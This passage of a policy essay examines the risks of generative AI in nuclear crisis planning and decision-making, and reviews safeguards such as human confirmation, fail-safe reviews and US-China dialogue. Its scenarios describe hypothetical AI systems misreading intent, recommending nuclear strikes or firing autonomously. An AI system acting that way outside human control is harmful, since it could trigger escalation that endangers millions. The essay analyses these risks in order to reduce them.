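### Simulated futures

Johnson used to be more hopeful about advice from AI modelling and simulation. In 2022, he recommended using them alongside ordinary tabletop wargames to find the conditions in which nuclear risks might arise. He repeated the idea in 2023, saying the aim was to challenge conventional wisdom and expose bias, not to predict.

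By May 2026 he was more worried about how such simulations affect the people who use them. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, published in the *European Journal of International Security*, Johnson (2026) coined the term "synthetic foresight" for AI simulations of an enemy's intentions and of how a crisis might unfold. Generative AI can produce these quickly, with maps, animations and exact percentages, and he fears that leaders will treat them as forecasts rather than explorations of what might happen.

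He describes three dangers. The first is that unlikely disasters come to seem normal. If a model keeps producing a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements, planners may start planning around it. The second is that software turns an ambiguous act into a confident judgement of hostile intent. His example is Iran's strike on an American base in Qatar in 2025, which Iran calibrated to avoid casualties. Human analysts read it as restraint, but he thinks an AI system might have classed it as aggression. The third is that a simulation can bring about what it predicts.

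A fictional crisis set in 2028 shows how that might happen. An American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that it could be a drill, but the admiral in charge remembers Pearl Harbor and American forces raise their alert level. Chinese software then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, China moves its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent. Johnson wrote his scenarios with help from ChatGPT and other models, partly to show what kind of crisis narrative such systems produce, so it is hard to tell how much of the slide towards war comes from the models and how much from him.

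Johnson's earlier advice and his later warning are mostly compatible, because planning and crisis advice are different jobs. A planning team has months to change the assumptions, rerun the model and discard the results, and no enemy is reacting to what it does. A commander in a crisis may see one number beside a countdown, and the other side will treat any alert he orders as evidence of his intent. Misjudged intent and self-fulfilling forecasts are therefore mainly dangers in a crisis. In the 2026 article, Johnson still recommends wargames with generative AI to study these dangers before a real crisis.

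The distinction doesn't address normalisation, though, which starts during planning. Leaders in a crisis choose from plans written in peacetime, so a bias in the planning model could affect the president's options even if no AI gives advice during the crisis. Johnson did not raise this problem in his 2022 and 2023 articles.

Johnson's remedies are mostly habits borrowed from other professions, such as the pilot's checklist and the doctor's pause to check a diagnosis, along with better training on what AI systems get wrong. He also cites a 2024 Taiwan wargame hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He counts this delay as a further risk because commanders need speed, although his own remedies also take time. If both haste and hesitation are dangerous, he needs to say how much checking is enough, but the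 commentary doesn't address this.

### The case for an AI adviser

Leo Keay, who simulates nuclear crises with language models, defends using AI for planning. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), he agrees that humans must decide and that AI should map possible paths to war without trying to predict which one will happen. But he argues that refusing to use AI would also be a risk, because nuclear theory is based on a handful of crises and a few wargames.

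Keay gives his model a body of doctrine, history and lessons from wargames, then runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. The scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. In the simulations, the first side to use nuclear weapons tends to do so when it is about to lose the conventional fighting in a region, well before its survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and clear victories are rare.

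Keay says that human tabletop exercises and other analysis led him to the same view of when first use is likely. But the agreement may partly reflect what he gave the model, which included lessons from wargames. He describes limited nuclear war as "dangerous, fragile and morally sobering – but not purely suicidal", which is the kind of conclusion that worries Johnson. It may be true, and leaders may need to know it, but it could also make them more willing to fight such a war.

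Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, goes further and would use AI during a war. He opposes giving it any authority over launches or targets, but wants commanders to have a model of how Chinese leaders would respond to each American option. Suppose the United States destroyed the naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. Peters imagines this output:

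| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Johnson's 2024 Island Freedom scenario centres on the same strike, and the table looks much like a Starfire display. The United States has never attacked China's nuclear-armed submarines in port, so there is no record for checking whether 10 per cent should be 1 or 40. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it, but there is no obvious way to find out whether it can do so in a nuclear crisis.

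But commanders would have to guess without a model too, and nobody can check their guesses either. McDermott (2026) lists overconfidence and the illusion of validity (unwarranted faith in one's own judgement) among the biases that affect leaders' decisions even when no AI is involved. A model that made planners write down their assumptions and compare several options might improve on unaided judgement, even if its percentages were wrong. This argument is strongest before a war, when someone has time to ask where the numbers came from.

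Who reads the numbers may matter as much. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, August 2026) applies the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between two kinds of expert forecaster. Hedgehogs interpret everything through one big idea, while foxes draw on many and change their minds more easily. Johnson argues that flexible and doctrinaire leaders will trust, question or override the same machine advice in different ways, and that this could affect deterrence and how rivals read each other's signals.

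Peters's invented figures give a combined 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response. A hedgehog who was sure that China would never use nuclear weapons first might dismiss that figure, while one who was sure that war was coming might take it as proof. A fox would be more likely to ask what could lower the chance. But a fox's willingness to revise a view could be a weakness if the new evidence were a high-confidence estimate from a bad model.

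## What Johnson asks governments to agree

A government can't know who will be in office when a crisis comes, so it needs safeguards that work under both cautious and reckless leaders. Johnson has recommended a number of them since 2021. A state could adopt some on its own, but others need a treaty or talks with a rival. He usually gives each a sentence or two, without explaining which route to war it would block.

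### Steps a state can take alone

At the end of his July 2022 article, Johnson wrote that nuclear weapon systems should be simple, protected against both traditional and digital threats, and separate from conventional forces wherever possible. He wanted the separation to apply to military doctrine as well as to hardware.

Separating nuclear and conventional systems would reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. With separate satellites, an enemy in a conventional war could destroy those supporting conventional forces and leave nuclear warning intact, so the owner would have less reason to expect a nuclear attack. Johnson says this would probably also rule out dual-use systems like those in his flash war scenario, where software for managing logistics ended up recommending a nuclear strike.

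Separation would be expensive because a state would have to build and staff a second set of satellites, radio links and command posts. Johnson doesn't discuss the cost or what a poorer state should separate first. Separation could also make nuclear forces easier to attack, since an enemy would know which satellites and bases to target. And it reassures a rival only if the rival can tell the two sets apart, so a state would have to reveal something about a network it would rather hide.

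Protecting networks from hackers would help mainly against accidents and catalytic war, because an outsider who can't get into a warning system can't make it show missiles that don't exist. In his March 2021 article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson also recommended adding backups to command systems, so that one failure wouldn't cut a government off from its forces. But backups make systems more complex by adding parts and connections, and a year later he was asking for simplicity. He had already warned in the 2021 article that technical solutions might create new vulnerabilities.

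Better network security would not stop the fake satellite images in one of Johnson's scenarios, because the forger posts them on social media without accessing a military system. To counter such fakes, he proposed using social media as an independent check on government threat assessments and spreading accurate information quickly. Social media is an odd choice for this check, since the fakes are already spreading there. He conceded that deepfakes and bots are extremely difficult to curtail once they go viral.

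Johnson recommended authentication codes in 2021 and again at the NTI seminar in 2023. Launch crews use these codes to confirm that an order comes from someone authorized to give it. They guard against forged orders and rogue officers, both of which could cause accidental escalation. The codes do not help when a president with valid codes believes a false warning.

For errors that still get through, Johnson wanted safeguards to contain the consequences, such as better training and having several people monitor events together. In 2025 he added that high-stakes military actions should require more than one human confirmation. How much this helps depends on where those people get their information. As an invented example, if each of three officers would accept a false alarm one time in ten, all three would accept it one time in a thousand if they judged independently, but this could rise to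 nearly one time in ten if they all relied on the same software's assessment.

An American false alarm in November 1979 shows why at least one of them needs another source. Someone had loaded a training tape into a working nuclear command computer. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to see the mistake.

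Johnson has doubts about training. In an earlier piece for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he considered whether recruitment, simulations and training could keep a machine's prediction separate from the human judgement that follows it. He expected bias, politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia and the pressure to move first to make the two hard to separate. In 2025 he recommended training without answering this objection.

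### Talks between rivals

At the NTI seminar, Johnson also called for confidence-building measures, especially more strategic dialogue. Such measures stop short of treaty limits but lower the risk that states will misread each other. Hotlines and advance notice are examples. In 2025 he added joint wargames, exchanges of best practice and more openness about how states design and use military AI.

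Dialogue would mainly help prevent inadvertent escalation. In the Taiwan wargame that Johnson cites, each side crossed red lines it didn't know about. Chinese and American officers who played such a game together might learn where some of those lines are and how quickly each side's software reacts to an alert. They would still hold a lot back, because a state that explains exactly what its system treats as an attack also tells its rival how to fool the system, or how far the rival can go without a response.

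A direct line between governments could also help with the other two routes. One government could use it to report that a drone had malfunctioned, or to deny an attack that a third party had staged. Johnson allowed for this in his scenario about the fake satellite images. But the other government would have to believe the message, and a real attacker might also claim its attack was an accident.

Johnson treats the United States and China as the most dangerous pair, but he addresses most of his recommendations to nuclear-armed states in general. In his September 2021 post, he wrote that success would require "all stakeholders" to see the benefit of a "coherent governance architecture" for military AI. He had used nearly the same sentence that January in an article for the Modern War Institute. By 2025 he was asking for "bilateral and multilateral dialogues" to share best practice and set norms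 for military AI, but he did not say which governments should meet first.

Other proposals are more direct. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance*, which covers what Washington and Beijing could do together, separates measures that would make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from those that would limit the harm once one had started.

The United States and China have since moved towards the kind of talks Johnson recommended, though nothing suggests that he influenced them. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026)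 reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The incident channel is probably more useful than the unwritten promise, because officials could use it during a crisis without first agreeing on what it means for a human to be "involved". Humans were "involved" even in the flash war Johnson describes.

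### Standards and treaties

Johnson makes his most ambitious requests in the 2025 policy note, where he asks for international safety standards for military AI and arms control agreements that restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. In his April 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, he had suggested strict rules on how and when AI systems can make decisions.

Safety standards would reduce accidents. Johnson wants states to test their systems in realistic simulations, under extreme conditions and against people trying to fool them, and to keep monitoring them once they are in service. He also wants operators to be able to follow a system's reasoning. But he doesn't say how reliable a system must be, who would test it or what would happen if it failed.

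The missing threshold matters because nuclear warning leaves little room for error. Software that assessed sensor data once an hour and wrongly reported an attack once in every 100,000 assessments would have an excellent error rate for most jobs, but it would still raise a false alarm about every 11 years.

Without agreed definitions, states can also endorse a standard without changing much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, counts sixty countries that have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Lin points out that each country decides for itself what words like "responsible" and "appropriate" mean.

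A ban on fully autonomous launch would rule out the automatic retaliation that Johnson rejected in 2023, and so remove the danger of a machine starting a war on a false signal. It would not have prevented the flash war he imagined. It also wouldn't cover the American warship that opens fire on its own in the 2025 version of Island Freedom, because the ship uses conventional weapons. Johnson also wants agreements to address autonomous weapons and "AI-enhanced command structures", but he says little about what these agreements would prohibit.

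Johnson was more sceptical about arms control in March 2021. He wrote that existing frameworks would "increasingly struggle" to deal with technologies like AI, and that a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems would do little to stop non-state or state-sponsored hackers. By 2025 he wanted governments to expand existing agreements, though he didn't say which ones. One obvious candidate was New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but it expired in February 2026, ten months after he published the note. China was never a party to it.

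Even with a suitable treaty, states would struggle to check that others were complying. Lin explains that older limits were easier to verify because states could use satellites to watch a rival build missile silos and submarines. AI development happens indoors and is mostly civilian. An inspector can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined cheat can disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Johnson proposes no method of inspection, and his appeal for transparency doesn't solve the problem, since a government can publish its rules for using AI without proving that it follows them.

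States can still keep an unverifiable promise if they would gain little by breaking it. Horowitz argues that armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons, which gives most nuclear powers a reason to keep humans in charge of launches with or without a treaty. But he expects states that are unsure of their second-strike capability to be less willing to sign, because they have more to gain from an automatic trigger. A ban would therefore be easiest to agree with states that already have little reason to automate launches.

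The closest Washington and Beijing have come to such a ban is a sentence from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, calls it the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. But Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, describes it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and says "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

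The sentence agreed with China is also narrower than American policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That could cover software that assesses warnings, while the sentence covers only the decision. Johnson worries most about the advice that reaches a leader beforehand, so the American wording would suit him better. Lin notes, though, that it is unclear how much of the process such commitments include.

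A ban on autonomous launch would also leave states free to use AI to hunt for each other's submarines and mobile missiles, which Johnson also worries about. Vaddi can imagine countries agreeing, in calmer times, to leave missile submarines alone. But he doubts that the United States would give up the ability to find them, because it is probably well ahead of its rivals in this area and its nuclear war plans include attacking the enemy's nuclear forces.

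### Measures that need less verification

A fail-safe review avoids the verification problem because a state examines only its own forces. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams describes these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new ones that take AI into account. She thinks AI may have invalidated two assumptions that earlier reviewers may have made, that systems mostly behave as designed and that adequate testing is possible.

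APLN's *Existential Need for Reducing US-China Nuclear Tensions* recommends that China and other nuclear powers conduct their own reviews, because a state can do so without dialogue or a treaty and can keep the findings secret. The United States finished its review in 2024, according to APLN (2025).

Reviews would make up for much of the missing detail in Johnson's advice. A team with access to classified plans could work out which networks to separate and how many confirmations to require, which an outside scholar can't do. It could also apply Lin's criteria for judging whether a use of AI is low-risk:

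- A mistake would do little harm.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to check the output.
- They can compare it with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Lin's example of a safer use is software that predicts when parts will wear out. The American adviser in Johnson's flash war would fail on at least the first four counts.

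Keeping a review secret makes it easier for governments to accept, but a rival gets no reassurance from findings it never sees. A government might also learn that a system is dangerous and keep it anyway, because it is more afraid of losing its missiles in a first strike.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which would let rivals reassure each other without inspections or showing each other their code. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two navies notified each other of certain activities and shared information to make a close encounter less likely to turn into a fight. States could do the same for autonomous systems they deploy, which might make it easier to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident.

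Horowitz expects modest benefits from this. He thinks the original agreement reduced the risk only mildly and that a new one would work best in peacetime. States may also worry that sharing information will reveal what their systems can do or help a rival improve its own.

Johnson's flash war starts with a collision between Taiwanese and Chinese craft. An agreement on such incidents between Washington and Beijing would not cover it, and Beijing, which claims Taiwan as part of China, is unlikely to sign one with Taipei. American officials could still use an incident channel to ask Beijing what it thought had happened. In Johnson's timeline, they would have 50 minutes before their own software recommended a show of force.
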